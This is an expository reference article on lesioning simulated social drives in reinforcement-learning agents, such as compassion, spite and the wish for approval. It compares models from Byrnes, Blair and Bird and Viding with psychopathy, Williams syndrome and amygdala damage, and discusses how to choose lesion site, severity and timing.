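# Lesion experiments on simulated social instincts: damaging an artificial agent's social drives and comparing it with human patients

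## What it means to damage a simulated social instinct

A lesion experiment on a simulated social instinct tests a theory about the innate basis of compassion, spite or the wish for approval. A researcher writes the theory as a program, runs it in an artificial agent, and then lesions the program by removing or distorting one part of it. The researcher then compares the agent with people whose social behaviour is atypical in a known way. The method comes from neuropsychologists, who learned much of what they know about the brain by studying patients who had lost part of it.

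Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained a simulated agent that could either eat or pass food to a partner with no food of its own. When the partner's hunger counted as part of the agent's own hunger, the agent learned to pass food across. Without that connection it kept the food, even in a version where the partner's hunger was one of its inputs. (Strictly speaking, nobody cut anything. Yoshida and Man trained a fresh agent for each version, so no agent that had already learned to share then lost the connection.)

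### Rewards and social drives

These agents learn by reinforcement. At every step the agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm shifts its choices towards those that bring the largest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The programmer writes the reward function, which is the rule that produces the number, and the agent learns how to act by trial and error.

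In the food-sharing case a quantity D stands for bodily need, and the reward at each step is proportional to how far D has fallen since the step before. For a solitary agent, D is just its own need. The connection between the two agents changes the sum:

D = D(self) + w × D(partner), with w = 0.5

The added term is a social drive, meaning an innate source of reward or punishment that depends on other individuals. "Innate" means that genes specify it in an animal, or that a programmer specifies it in an agent before learning starts. Passing food is a behavior the agent learns because it lowers D, rather than the drive itself. Setting w to zero removes the drive but leaves the inputs, memory and learning algorithm unchanged, which makes the damage more selective than that from any stroke or surgery.

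Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks people have many drives like this. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts out more or less random and learns within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits, some of which act as a reward function. They make food feel good when a person is hungry and make pain feel bad. Byrnes holds that they also make a friend's pain feel bad and an enemy's pain feel good.

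In *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* (2022, revised 2025), Byrnes argues that such drives are innate, using the wish to be liked and admired as his example. Small children crave admiration even when it does them no practical good, and so do adults. Byrnes would rather hear that Tom Hanks thinks well of him than that some obscure official does, even if the official could do more for him. He also believes the wish exists in all cultures but varies greatly between individuals, and is apparently almost absent in some psychopaths. To him, this looks more like variation in sensitivity to pain than variation in a learned habit. This last point is weak, since learned habits also vary a great deal. The evidence from rodents is stronger, because experimenters have found groups of hypothalamic neurons that orchestrate innate social reactions, though this is far from showing that a person's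 wish for approval is innate. An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* that is sympathetic to the two-part picture still calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

### Writing an instinct down

A specification describes a social drive exactly enough to program it. It gives the inputs, the parts, how the parts combine, and the output. Byrnes asks for "legible pseudocode", program-like text that a person can read, and he wants it to fit everyday behaviour, evolution and the wiring of neurons.

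Byrnes's sketch of imprinting in geese is an example. A gosling will spend weeks following whatever suitable object it saw between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, usually its mother but possibly a boot. In Byrnes's version, a crude innate detector fires at anything roughly mother-like. During the critical hours, each firing trains a short-term predictor, which is a learned unit that predicts an innate reaction from what the animal is perceiving or thinking. The predictor learns to respond to that particular object's appearance. Its training then stops permanently, and from that point its output feeds a reward for staying close to the object.

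Byrnes offers this model as practice and does not claim that it is correct biology. But it is specific enough to predict the effects of particular kinds of damage, unlike the loose statement that geese have an instinct to follow their mothers. If an experimenter silences the detector during the critical hours, the predictor never learns and the gosling follows nothing. Silencing the detector a week later should make no difference, unless, as Byrnes allows, it also helps with the following itself. If the predictor's training never switches off, the gosling may switch from its mother to the next mother-like thing it encounters.

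Human drives are harder to specify. A remark about politics can make a person feel ashamed, but genes cannot encode in advance which neurons will come to represent politics. Any specification has to explain how a fixed circuit can respond to concepts that the brain learned later. Byrnes proposes an explanation, but he describes his accounts of particular human drives as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

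### Why anyone wants the specification

Byrnes's motive is the design of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the broad competence of a human mind, and in particular one that works by algorithms like the brain's. The programmers of such a system could give it any reward function they liked, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) calls this choice by far the most important point of intervention. The human reward function is the only working example of one that leads, some of the time, to compassion and respect for norms. Yet Byrnes complains in the closing post of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised 2026) that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and practically none on what the brain rewards. He gives reverse-engineering human social instincts five stars out of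 five as a research priority.

*Two Paths Forward* (2022), an earlier post in the series, proposes that designers edit human social instincts before copying them, turning schadenfreude down, possibly to zero, and compassion up. Byrnes thinks the two circuits are separable but expects side effects. By 2026 he had specified that he would leave out the drives to see enemies suffer and to pick fights with them, and would keep sympathy and the wish for approval together. He worries that sympathy alone would push a powerful system to maximise pleasure and sacrifice everything else people care about.

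Each of these edits is in effect a lesion. An engineer who deletes spite from a human-like design needs to know what else changes, and can test this easily in a small simulated agent. The specification will also probably be incomplete. Byrnes suggests that we might realistically hope to understand the fifth of the circuitry responsible for most of the behaviour. If so, it would help to know which failures result from leaving out the rest.

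Byrnes proposes tests on real brains. He wants neuroscientists to work out what the small cell groups of the hypothalamus do, and to map the complete wiring of a mouse brain and eventually a human one. This work could show whether a proposed circuit exists. A simulated lesion can't show that, but it can show whether the circuit, if it existed, would produce ordinary social behaviour when intact and recognisable problems when damaged.

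### The logic of lesions

A dissociation occurs when damage impairs one ability and spares another. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes one in patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex. They lose norms that people usually follow without thinking, such as the norm against making sexual advances to strangers. They can still follow the same norm as an explicit rule, but this takes effort and they often fail. This suggests that automatic and deliberate norm-following depend on partly different machinery.

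In simulated agents too, removing concern for a partner can stop cooperation while leaving the ability to predict the partner intact. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds. In this game both players do well if both cooperate, but each does better still by betraying the other. Each agent scored its options by adding (1 − λ) times its own expected outcome to λ times its partner's, so λ measures concern for the partner. Agents that learned to predict their partner but had λ set to zero never achieved mutual cooperation. With the same prediction machinery and λ set to 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. Psychologists make a similar distinction in people between cognitive empathy, knowing what another individual feels or thinks,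 and affective empathy, being moved by it.

A dissociation on its own has a dull rival explanation. Perhaps the impaired task is simply harder, and any damage at all would hit it first. This is why neuropsychologists prize the double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs ability A and spares B while another kind impairs B and spares A. Memory research supplies the textbook pair. The patient H.M., after surgery on both temporal lobes, could repeat a string of digits normally but could form almost no lasting memories of events. The patient K.F., with damage elsewhere, could hold only a digit or two in mind and yet learned lists over the long term quite well. If long-term learning were merely the harder task, K.F. should not exist. (Double dissociations have limits of their own, and neuropsychologists still argue about how much they prove.)

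The Prisoner's Dilemma agents do not demonstrate a double dissociation. That would require another agent with its concern intact and its prediction damaged, one that forecast its partner's moves poorly but still cooperated. Albarracin and colleagues did not include such an agent in their comparison.

### Three human conditions, two questions

Three conditions supply the human side of the comparison.

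Psychopathy is a personality pattern marked by callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and lack of remorse. Clinicians usually measure it with a checklist based on interviews and records. People with strong psychopathic traits often know what others feel, so they are the obvious comparison for an agent that can still predict others' feelings but has lost its concern for them.

Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition in which one copy of chromosome 7 is missing a stretch of about 25 genes. People with it tend to approach strangers with striking friendliness, and most also have some intellectual disability and considerable anxiety.

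The amygdala is a small, almond-shaped structure deep in each temporal lobe. People can lose it through surgery, infection or Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited disorder. In some patients, the disease destroys only the cortex-like basolateral part. Patients with damage on both sides often have trouble recognising fear in faces, and some are unusually trusting of strangers.

Of amygdala damage, Williams syndrome and psychopathy, only amygdala damage is a lesion in the medical sense. Williams syndrome is present from conception, and there is no agreed injury that causes psychopathy. Byrnes also places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, so on his account damage there would impair learned predictors but leave the innate drives intact. Deleting a term from an agent's reward function therefore doesn't simulate amygdala damage, because it removes an innate drive.

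Whether a damaged agent behaves like one of these groups depends on which tasks and comparison group are used, and on how close a match is required. Even a good match can leave open what the resemblance shows about the circuit. For example, Albarracin and colleagues gave some agents a negative weight on the partner's outcome, so that the partner's loss counted as a gain. Pairs of these spiteful agents betrayed each other in every round, while pairs of merely selfish agents did so in 99.9 per cent of rounds. If a group of patients also betrayed their partners nearly every time, both kinds of damage would match them, and researchers could not use the game to tell malice from indifference.

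The same team notes that its dissociation depends little on its framework, since any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes should show it. This makes the finding more robust but much less useful for choosing between rival circuits.

### How far the work has got

Existing studies mostly cover separate parts of such an experiment. The food-sharing and Prisoner's Dilemma studies remove concern for others and measure what happens, but neither compares its agents with patients. *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness* (2020) comes closer to a clinical comparison, because disrupting or biasing simulated perspective-taking produced behaviour that resembled autism in some runs and social anxiety in others. Those conditions differ from the three above, and checking for resemblance to a condition's characteristic features is a looser test than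 scoring an agent against patients' results.

Other researchers describe a clinical profile to the agent instead of damaging one of its drives. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026) gave language-model agents written personas for different types of childhood aggression and ran 1,920 simulated interactions. The types behaved differently, in line with the theory behind the personas. The raters' prompts did not mention the theory, which reduced the risk of biased scoring. But because the personas already described each profile, the result cannot show which broken mechanism would produce it. The agents also reacted too readily in neutral situations, and the differences between types were sharper than they are in people.

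The most direct attempt to program Byrnes's instincts is aintelope, a project that three people in Hamburg announced in 2022 in answer to his call. Within a few months they had a toy world, a simple reinforcement-learning agent and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts. They hoped to show that a few simple instincts could shape complex behaviour, shorten training and, in groups of agents, lead to something like altruism or honesty. They kept the code private because of its potential impact. By early 2024 the team had grown and won a grant for two of its members. It reported work on agents with several instincts and on faster learning, but no lesion experiments and no results on whether the instincts made agents prosocial.

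None of this work damages a proposed circuit for human social instincts in a learning agent and compares the result with psychopathy, Williams syndrome or amygdala damage. Such a study may still exist, possibly in computational psychiatry, artificial-life research or AI alignment. These fields use different terms for the same kind of change, including "lesion", "ablation" and "parameter change".

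## Proposed circuits and the parts that can be removed

To damage a social drive, an experimenter first needs a description that divides it into separate parts. Steven Byrnes has proposed one that is meant to be programmed. Two accounts from psychology, James Blair's theory of psychopathy and the model of empathy that Geoffrey Bird and Essi Viding proposed in 2014, are further from being programs, but they have the advantage of being based on data from people with the relevant conditions.

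### How the circuit reads another person's feelings

Byrnes's "compassion / spite circuit" turns another person's apparent pleasure or displeasure into reward or punishment. Most of the difficulty is in getting that input, because a fixed circuit has to respond to a learned concept such as "Zoe is upset". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* develops an answer in steps.

The first step is a set of crude innate detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, gait, voices and touch. Byrnes is confident that they exist because nearly all animals have innate behaviour reserved for their own species, such as mating, parenting and herding. He proposes that the detectors all switch on a single signal, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.)

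With detectors alone, other people would matter only while they were in sight or earshot. Short-term predictors can also raise the flag when nobody else is present. Each predictor has an input, an output and a supervisor, which is the signal treated as the correct answer during training. The predictor learns from the gap between its output and the supervisor. Here the supervisor is the flag, so the predictor learns to respond to a friend's name or the thought of an absent friend, and its output can then raise the flag.

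In a 2025 follow-up, *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains why this extension has to come before the reward. If seeing a spider were punishing but knowing that one is nearby were not, closing one's eyes would bring relief, and a learning agent would soon discover this. The agent would also get relief when a suffering friend left the room.

The flag's second effect is the most original part of the proposal. When the flag switches on, it withdraws attention from the observer's own body for a fraction of a second. The part of the cortex that models bodily feelings normally has to match the body's signals. While attention is withdrawn, it doesn't have to, and it settles into whatever state best fits the rest of the observer's thoughts. A reflex has just turned those thoughts towards Zoe, so if she looks stressed, the observer's model of stress becomes active, even if the observer is calm.

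Another short-term predictor takes this model of bodily feelings as its input. Over the observer's life, it has learned that the body is stressed when the model represents stress. When the model represents Zoe, the same predictor outputs Zoe's stress in a form that a fixed innate circuit can use.

The predictor must not learn during these moments, because the observer's own body is calm and the predictor's output would register as an error and gradually be trained away. Byrnes therefore sets the learning rate to zero whenever attention leaves the body.

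He contrasts this predictor with one that uses visual information. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, the visual predictor learns that her approach usually means stress for the observer, while the predictor based on bodily feelings tracks how Zoe seems to feel. Damage to one predictor may therefore leave the other intact.

Byrnes hesitates to call any of this empathy. It lasts a fraction of a second and may be only a learned association between Zoe and the concept of stress. It is also limited to feelings. The innate circuits have signals for bodily arousal, temperature and goosebumps but not for saxophones, so they cannot react when a person imagines Zoe looking at one.

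### From a feeling to a reward

The next part is a gate. When the predictor's output indicates pleasure or displeasure, the circuit attributes that feeling to the other person if the flag is on and to the observer if it is off.

When a "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter is positive, the other person's pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is punishing. When it is negative, both effects reverse, and an extremely negative value triggers a physical attack. Byrnes does not specify the circuits that calculate this parameter, but he suggests that one factor is repeated association with good things, such as food, which gradually moves a person towards "friend".

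Finally, bodily arousal scales the result. A neighbour and a boss may both count as friends, but people find dealings with the boss more important and react more strongly to the boss's mood. Byrnes attributes this to a brief jump in arousal when the observer recognises someone. This arousal is the observer's own, not a simulation of the other person's.

Byrnes draws all this as boxes and arrows, without an equation. The following formalisation is this reference's own:

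social reward = k × C × A × F × P

C is the flag (0 or 1), A is arousal, F runs from +1 for a friend to −1 for an enemy, P is the other person's apparent pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative), and k sets the overall strength. The social reward, which is the product of these factors, is negative when a friend is in pain, positive when an enemy is in pain, and zero if any factor is zero.

The formula is simpler than Byrnes's proposal. He thinks that very high arousal can feel bad by itself (he calls this being overwhelmed), so in his proposal A does more than multiply. He also expects F to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as with hunger and fullness, so an experimenter might silence the "friend" group alone. The formula also leaves out learning. If the predictor never stopped training, the fault would appear only gradually, as P faded towards zero.

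### Four rewards from one circuit

*Social drives 1* sorts the circuit's output by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the observer.

| | Other person's thoughts are elsewhere | Other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting friends to like and admire one |
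| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

Sympathy and schadenfreude follow directly from the sign of F. Approval is harder to derive, because the circuit has no input for what the other person is thinking about. Byrnes's explanation is that the innate detectors respond strongly when somebody makes eye contact, turns to face the observer or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about the observer. The circuit therefore disproportionately picks up feelings about the observer, who learns to want to be liked. If the other person is an enemy, the observer finds it rewarding to upset them for the same reason.

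Byrnes used to think that people want approval from others in proportion to how much they like or admire them. He now thinks it depends on how high the stakes feel (A in the formula). One of his examples is his nine-year-old, who craves his parents' admiration but hardly cared when a four-year-old idolised him. The example fits both theories, since the nine-year-old presumably admires his parents more than he admires the four-year-old. Byrnes accepts that the two theories often predict the same thing.

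If sympathy and the wish for approval come from one circuit, they should be strong or weak together, but Byrnes's impression is that some people are driven much more by one than the other. He explains this with an imaginary woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision or to distant voices but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so her wish for approval is strong relative to her compassion. He suggests that many autistic people show the reverse, because they respond readily to people in the background and find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. He also infers that thrill-seekers and others with low arousal should care more about status relative to compassion, but he has not checked this.

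An experimenter can remove schadenfreude and provocation together by preventing F from falling below zero, which leaves the agent indifferent to its enemies. No such edit removes approval but keeps sympathy, because both rewards depend on every factor. To separate them, the experimenter would have to change what triggers the detectors and the arousal response, as in Phoebe's case.

Mild versions of several lesions occur in ordinary life. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which sympathy fails in healthy people. The observer may not think about the sufferer, or may focus on something like a deformity and not register the sufferer as a person. In both cases, C stays at zero. The observer may also see the sufferer as an enemy (F) or as unimportant (A), or wrongly believe that the sufferer is doing well (P).

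Byrnes adds that people have a motive to bring these failures about, because a friend's suffering is unpleasant and looking away is often easier than helping. An undamaged simulated agent would have the same motive, so an agent with only sympathy might learn to avoid partners in distress and look callous. Byrnes suggests that people don't always look away partly because of drives such as approval and love, and partly because anxiety holds their attention on the problem. An experimenter who leaves these out may have trouble telling the intact agent from the damaged one.

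### Where Byrnes places the parts

The drive itself belongs to the Steering Subsystem, while the amygdala, in the Learning Subsystem, is one of several homes for short-term predictors. The removable parts of Byrnes's circuit are these:

| Part | Place in the formula | Byrnes's guess at its location |
|---|---|---|
| Innate detectors of people | feed C | Brainstem, including the superior colliculus for sight and the inferior colliculus for sound |
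| "Thinking of a conspecific" flag | C | Hypothalamus, perhaps its medial preoptic area |
| Predictor that raises the flag for absent people | feeds C | Amygdala, lateral septum or nucleus accumbens |
| Withdrawal of attention from one's own body | feeds P | Unknown; perhaps signals that use acetylcholine or serotonin |
| Switch that stops the predictor's learning | protects P over time | Unknown; perhaps acetylcholine again |
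| Predictor that reads feelings from the bodily model | P | Medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex |
| Friend-or-enemy parameter | F | Probably the medial hypothalamus |
| Arousal response | A | Locus coeruleus in the brainstem, with a visual predictor of arousal in the amygdala |
| Overall strength of the drive | k | Hypothalamus and brainstem |

On this map, amygdala damage would mainly weaken the learned sense of who matters, which feeds A. It might also disturb memories of who is a friend. It would largely spare the ability to read other people's feelings, which Byrnes places in the cortex. But that division is his guess, and he makes it only for arousal. Extending it to pleasure and displeasure is a further guess.

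He also warns that a box in his diagrams may not correspond to a single group of cells. The signal for another person's pleasure or displeasure could come from one group, two groups that inhibit each other, or something else. A programmer can delete that signal from a simulated agent with one line of code, even if no injury or disease could remove it from a brain.

Byrnes writes that his confidence "gradually decreases as you proceed through the article". He calls the innate detectors, the short-term predictors and the division into two subsystems "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the attention mechanism and the reading of feelings. The particular social drives come last, so the formula summarizes the part of his theory he is least sure of. In May 2026 he posted a revised preprint, which he still describes as a sketch.

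The animal evidence doesn't add much. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat, and will free a trapped rat if they are friendly towards it. Byrnes points out that a simpler drive could explain this, such as one that makes a happy squeak rewarding to hear. He found no evidence either way on whether rats will make an effort to spite a rat they hate. In a footnote to *Social drives 1*, he also grants that there was no particular reason to expect a single circuit rather than "two or three or seven".

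### Blair's two models of psychopathy

In various social species, an attacker stops when its victim shows signs of submission. Starting from this observation, Blair proposed in the 1990s that humans have a similar mechanism, which suppresses aggression when the other person shows distress. He called it the violence inhibition mechanism. Metapsychology's *The Psychopath* describes it as innate and shared by many mammals.

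Blair gave this mechanism a role in moral development as well as in stopping fights. From about the age of three, children judge that hitting someone would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but they don't judge breaking a dress code that way. Blair attributed the difference to the victim's distress, which regularly accompanies hitting but not dress code violations. Somebody born without the mechanism should therefore distinguish less between the two kinds of wrongdoing, and Blair reported this pattern in people with psychopathy.

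*Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995) recommends presenting such theories as causal models that link genes, physiology, cognition, social surroundings and behaviour across development. Such a model shows what should happen if a mechanism is missing. A programmer implementing it would still have to decide how much distress stops an attack, and for how long.

The violence inhibition mechanism was one of four models that Blair (2005), in *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy*, reviewed, together with theories based on frontal lobe dysfunction, poor fear and difficulty in shifting attention. Two years later, Blair (2007), in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, put learning at the centre. The new account runs as follows:

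1. A person harms someone, and the temporal cortex represents the act.
2. The victim's fear or sadness is unpleasant to the person who caused it.
3. The amygdala links the act with that unpleasantness.
4. When the person next considers the act, the amygdala sends an expectation of something bad to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes.
5. This area represents how good or bad the outcome would be, and other systems use the information to choose an action.

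The 1995 mechanism inhibits a harmful act once the victim shows distress. In the 2007 account, a person who has learned from earlier distress avoids the act in advance. The prospect of a victim's distress doesn't deter people with psychopathy in this way, which helps explain why they are prone to planned, goal-directed aggression as well as angry outbursts.

Blair gives no equations, but a textbook learning rule can express the core of the model. (The translation is again this reference's own.) Let V be the learned value of a harmful act, d the victim's distress and α the speed of learning. After each harmful act,

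V ← V + α × (−d − V)

so that V moves step by step towards −d. When the agent considers the act again, it adds g × V to whatever it expects to gain, where g is the influence of the prefrontal representation. With d set to zero from the start, the agent never learns that harm is bad. With α set to zero in adulthood, it keeps its old lessons but learns no new ones. With g set to zero, its lessons survive and have no effect on what it does.

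These differences bear on a problem that Blair raises. Brain scans show reduced activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex of people with psychopathy, but they cannot show whether that area is faulty or receives less input from the amygdala. Blair suspects both. In a simulation, researchers can damage the area and its input from the amygdala separately. In animal studies, however, early amygdala damage also disrupts the later development of the prefrontal area. A simulation as simple as this one would miss that effect because its parts do not grow.

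The removable parts in Blair's two accounts are:

- the brake that stops an attack when the victim shows distress (the 1995 version)
- the unpleasantness of another person's fear or sadness
- the amygdala's learned link between an act and that unpleasantness
- the pathway from the amygdala to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex
- the prefrontal representation of the expected outcome
- the amygdala's feedback to the temporal cortex, which draws attention to emotionally important things

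Deleting the whole amygdala from such a program would imitate psychopathy too crudely. Blair points out that some abilities linked to the amygdala, such as judging a person's state of mind from their eyes, remain intact in people with psychopathy.

Blair, like Byrnes, treats the amygdala as a site of learning, but he is less definite about where the innate drive is located. He says only that people are predisposed to find others' distress unpleasant, and he attributes emotional responses to "the amygdala and other structures". If the amygdala produces the unpleasantness, destroying it removes the drive, whereas on Byrnes's account the drive would survive. Blair's model also has nothing like the friend-or-enemy parameter, so damage can make an agent built on it callous but not spiteful.

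### Bird and Viding's self-to-other model

Bird and Viding set out to explain how one person comes to feel what another feels and to recognise the feeling as the other's. They drew on data from people with psychopathy, autism and alexithymia (difficulty identifying one's own emotions), and wanted one model to account for the different problems with empathy in all three conditions.

The model has two routes by which an observer can pick up an emotion. An "affective cue classification system" sorts facial expressions and tones of voice, while a "situation understanding system" works from circumstances. Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, illustrate the second system with an observer who sees people dressed in black at a cemetery, infers that they are at a funeral, and from that infers that they are sad.

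Another person's emotion then produces a matching emotion in the observer. Alone, this is emotional contagion, as when one baby's crying upsets another. For contagion to become empathy, the observer must also recognise whose emotion it is. Bird and Viding attribute this recognition to a self/other switch. Van Dongen (2020) explains in *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* that the switch defaults to "self" and needs information from theory of mind to move to "other". Theory of mind is the ability to represent what oneself and other people believe, want and feel.

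The switch resembles Byrnes's flag, since both mark a feeling as somebody else's. But crude innate detectors can set the flag at once, while the switch depends on a sophisticated ability that develops over years. Byrnes's proposal also requires only a momentary reading of the other person's feeling, whereas in the self-to-other model the observer comes to share it.

Researchers have suggested brain areas for some of these functions. *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing* links contagion to circuits that respond to both one's own and other people's feelings, such as the anterior cingulate cortex, and the separation of self from other to the right inferior parietal cortex. The responses to one's own and other people's feelings overlap only partly. Van Dongen describes scans in which the anterior cingulate and the anterior insula responded both to a person's own pain and to someone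 else's, but were connected to different networks in each case.

The removable parts are:

- the classification of emotional cues
- the understanding of situations
- the step from a recognised emotion to a shared one
- theory of mind
- the self/other switch

Faults in different parts should produce different problems. In *Dissecting empathy*, Lockwood, Bird and colleagues associate psychopathy with trouble resonating with other people's emotions, and autism with trouble taking their perspective. The first problem would correspond to a break between recognising an emotion and sharing it, and the second to damage in theory of mind. Alexithymia fits best as a problem in representing emotions generally, including one's own.

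If the switch were stuck on "self", an agent like the food-sharing one might mistake its partner's hunger for its own and look for food to eat.

The model ends with a shared feeling and a label for whose it is, but a learning agent also needs a reward. Van Dongen notes that sharing somebody's distress can lead either to concern for them or to a self-centred wish to escape it. A programmer would have to add a rule to determine which response follows, perhaps by counting the partner's need as part of the agent's own. It is also unclear how much of the model is innate, since infants might learn contagion itself through contact with other people.

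### How close each one is to a program

Blair's 2007 account is the easiest to program. It needs an agent that can harm a partner, a partner that signals distress, and the learning rule above. The programmer still has to choose the parameter values. Blair also leaves open what makes people consider an act immoral rather than just bad and best avoided, so a working program would model only the avoidance of harmful acts.

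The reward formula for Byrnes's circuit is easy to implement if the programmer supplies C, A, F and P directly. But lesions would then test little more than the formula's multiplication, because the agent would lack the attention mechanism and the predictors, which are Byrnes's answer to the hardest part of the problem.

A faithful version of Byrnes's proposal needs an agent with bodily states of its own, a learned model of the world that includes both itself and others, and attention that can shift between them. The agent must also recognise in its partner the outward signs of feelings it has had itself. This all looks feasible in a small simulated world. However, Byrnes doesn't specify the learning architecture or a complete rule for F. Two careful programmers could build quite different agents from his description, and the same lesion might affect those agents differently.

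Bird and Viding's model is the furthest from being a working program. Software can already classify facial expressions, but the model's "situation understanding" and "theory of mind" components together cover much of human intelligence. In a toy world, the programmer would have to replace each of these two components with a few handwritten rules, and the results of damaging them would depend heavily on those rules.

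The proposals also differ in which patients they could be used to imitate. Only Byrnes's circuit has parts for spite and the desire for approval, so an experimenter who wants an agent that is unusually spiteful or hungry for approval has to start there. Bird and Viding's model is the better starting point for imitating patients who have difficulty working out what other people think. Byrnes leaves that ability to the cortex, so impairing it in his kind of agent would mean damaging what the agent has learned about other minds while leaving its social drive intact.

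## Choosing where, how and when to damage the circuit

An experimenter with a working circuit has to decide which part to damage, how, how severely, and at what stage of the agent's training. Timing needs the most care because the human conditions begin at different ages. Williams syndrome is present from birth and psychopathy usually develops in childhood, but many neurological patients grew up normally before their injury.

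### Where

The most obvious target is the drive itself, such as the weight on the partner's hunger in the food-sharing experiment. Removing the drive fits the hypothesis that callous people have information about others but get no reward from it. If the problem seems to be in noticing people at all, an innate detector is the better target. Damaging a learned predictor fits people who notice others but misread them, and on Byrnes's account it is also the natural way to imitate amygdala damage.

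Cutting the connection between two parts can have different effects from deleting either part. In Byrnes's circuit, an agent without the "thinking of a conspecific" flag never picks up Zoe's stress. If the experimenter cuts only the connection from the flag to the gate that attributes the feeling to the agent or to Zoe, the agent still picks up her stress but mistakes it for its own. Zoe's company should then upset the agent, which looks like emotional contagion rather than indifference.

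Emery, Capitanio and colleagues (2001), in *The Effects of Bilateral Lesions of the Amygdala on Dyadic Social Interactions*, point out that older methods of destroying a monkey's amygdala also cut nerve fibres passing through it and often damaged the neighbouring cortex. This extra damage may have caused some of the severe social problems seen in early studies. Emery and colleagues instead injected ibotenic acid, which kills cell bodies but spares passing fibres. A programmer who deletes a group of units from a trained network risks similar unintended damage, because the units labelled "detector" may also carry other information.

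### How

Each kind of lesion is a one-line change to a signal x:

| Lesion | Operation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | x → 0 | The part is missing |
| Lower gain | x → gx, with 0 < g < 1 | The part works but responds weakly |
| Noise | x → x + ε, with ε random | The part is unreliable |
| Frozen learning | x = f(input, θ), with Δθ → 0 | A predictor keeps its learned settings θ but cannot change them |
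| Wrong signal | x → y | The part receives some other signal, such as a different partner's feelings |
| Fixed value | x → c | The part is stuck, whatever happens |

Removal is the easiest lesion to program and often the least informative. The formula for Byrnes's circuit multiplies five factors, so setting any of them to zero removes the social reward, and five different lesions can produce the same indifferent agent. Lowering the gain has the same weakness, since halving any one factor halves the product.

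Fixing a parameter at one value separates the factors better. An agent with the friend-or-enemy parameter stuck at +1 sympathises with its enemies. If arousal is stuck, a stranger's bad mood matters as much to the agent as its boss's. An agent with noise added to its reading of feelings cares about others but often acts on a mistaken idea of how they feel.

A unit in a trained network may never be at zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can also give the rest of the network an unfamiliar input. Any odd behaviour may then come from that input rather than from the missing information. Fixing the unit at its usual average reduces the problem. Substituting a wrong signal, such as a recording of the partner's hunger from an earlier day, reduces it further, because the recording varies as much as the real signal but has no connection with the partner's present state.

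### How much

An experimenter who tries only full removal can miss effects that change direction as the damage grows. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, found such an effect in a neural network that learned past tenses. They trained it on 500 invented verbs, most of which followed a rule like the English "-ed". The intact network then applied the rule correctly to 77 per cent of new verbs. Networks with milder damage before training, which still meant losing about half of all connections, did better than that, while networks with the severest damage did worse. If the experimenters had tested only the milder damage, they might have concluded that damage helps.

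Very large and very small lesions also hide differences between abilities, because scores reach the bottom or the top of the scale. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith used a 50 per cent lesion to find out what each part of a second network did, because it left scores in the middle. They also made their first network about five times larger than the task required, because lesions in very small networks can produce patterns that are due only to the network's size.

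Biological lesions are seldom complete. Kazama and Bachevalier (2013) reported in *Effects of Selective Neonatal Amygdala Damage on Concurrent Discrimination Learning* that the damage in their monkeys averaged 62.5 per cent of the amygdala. An agent with g = 0.4 may therefore be a fairer match for a patient than one with g = 0. Testing a series of g values also shows the order in which abilities fail, which may differ between two circuits that end in the same total failure.

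### When, and whether learning continues

Damage before training is the nearest equivalent of Williams syndrome or psychopathy. Damage midway through training can represent a childhood injury, and damage after training can represent an adult's stroke or operation. People continue to learn after an injury, so an agent that represents a patient should too. An agent with learning switched off doesn't match any patient, but it lets the experimenter separate the immediate effect of the lesion from what the agent learns afterwards.

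Damaging a drive may have no immediate effect. In an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, reward changes behaviour only through learning. If a researcher trained the food-sharing agent, then turned learning off and set the weight on the partner's hunger to zero, the agent would go on passing food as before. Damaging a detector or predictor can change behaviour at once, provided the agent uses its output to choose actions.

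If learning is left on, the effects of losing a drive should appear gradually. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that seems good in itself because it was active just before a reward. He says a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward, and that the brain otherwise unlearns it "promptly". Someone who has a thoroughly miserable time doing a favourite activity might try it once more, but probably not ten more times. He contrasts this with imprinting, in which learning stops permanently.

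"Promptly" still means several experiences. Suppose that helping has a learned value V, that each act of helping now brings no reward, and that the agent learns at rate α. After n such acts the value is

V × (1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 0.1, about half the value remains after seven acts and a tenth after 22. An agent that rarely meets anyone in need could seem unharmed for a long time.

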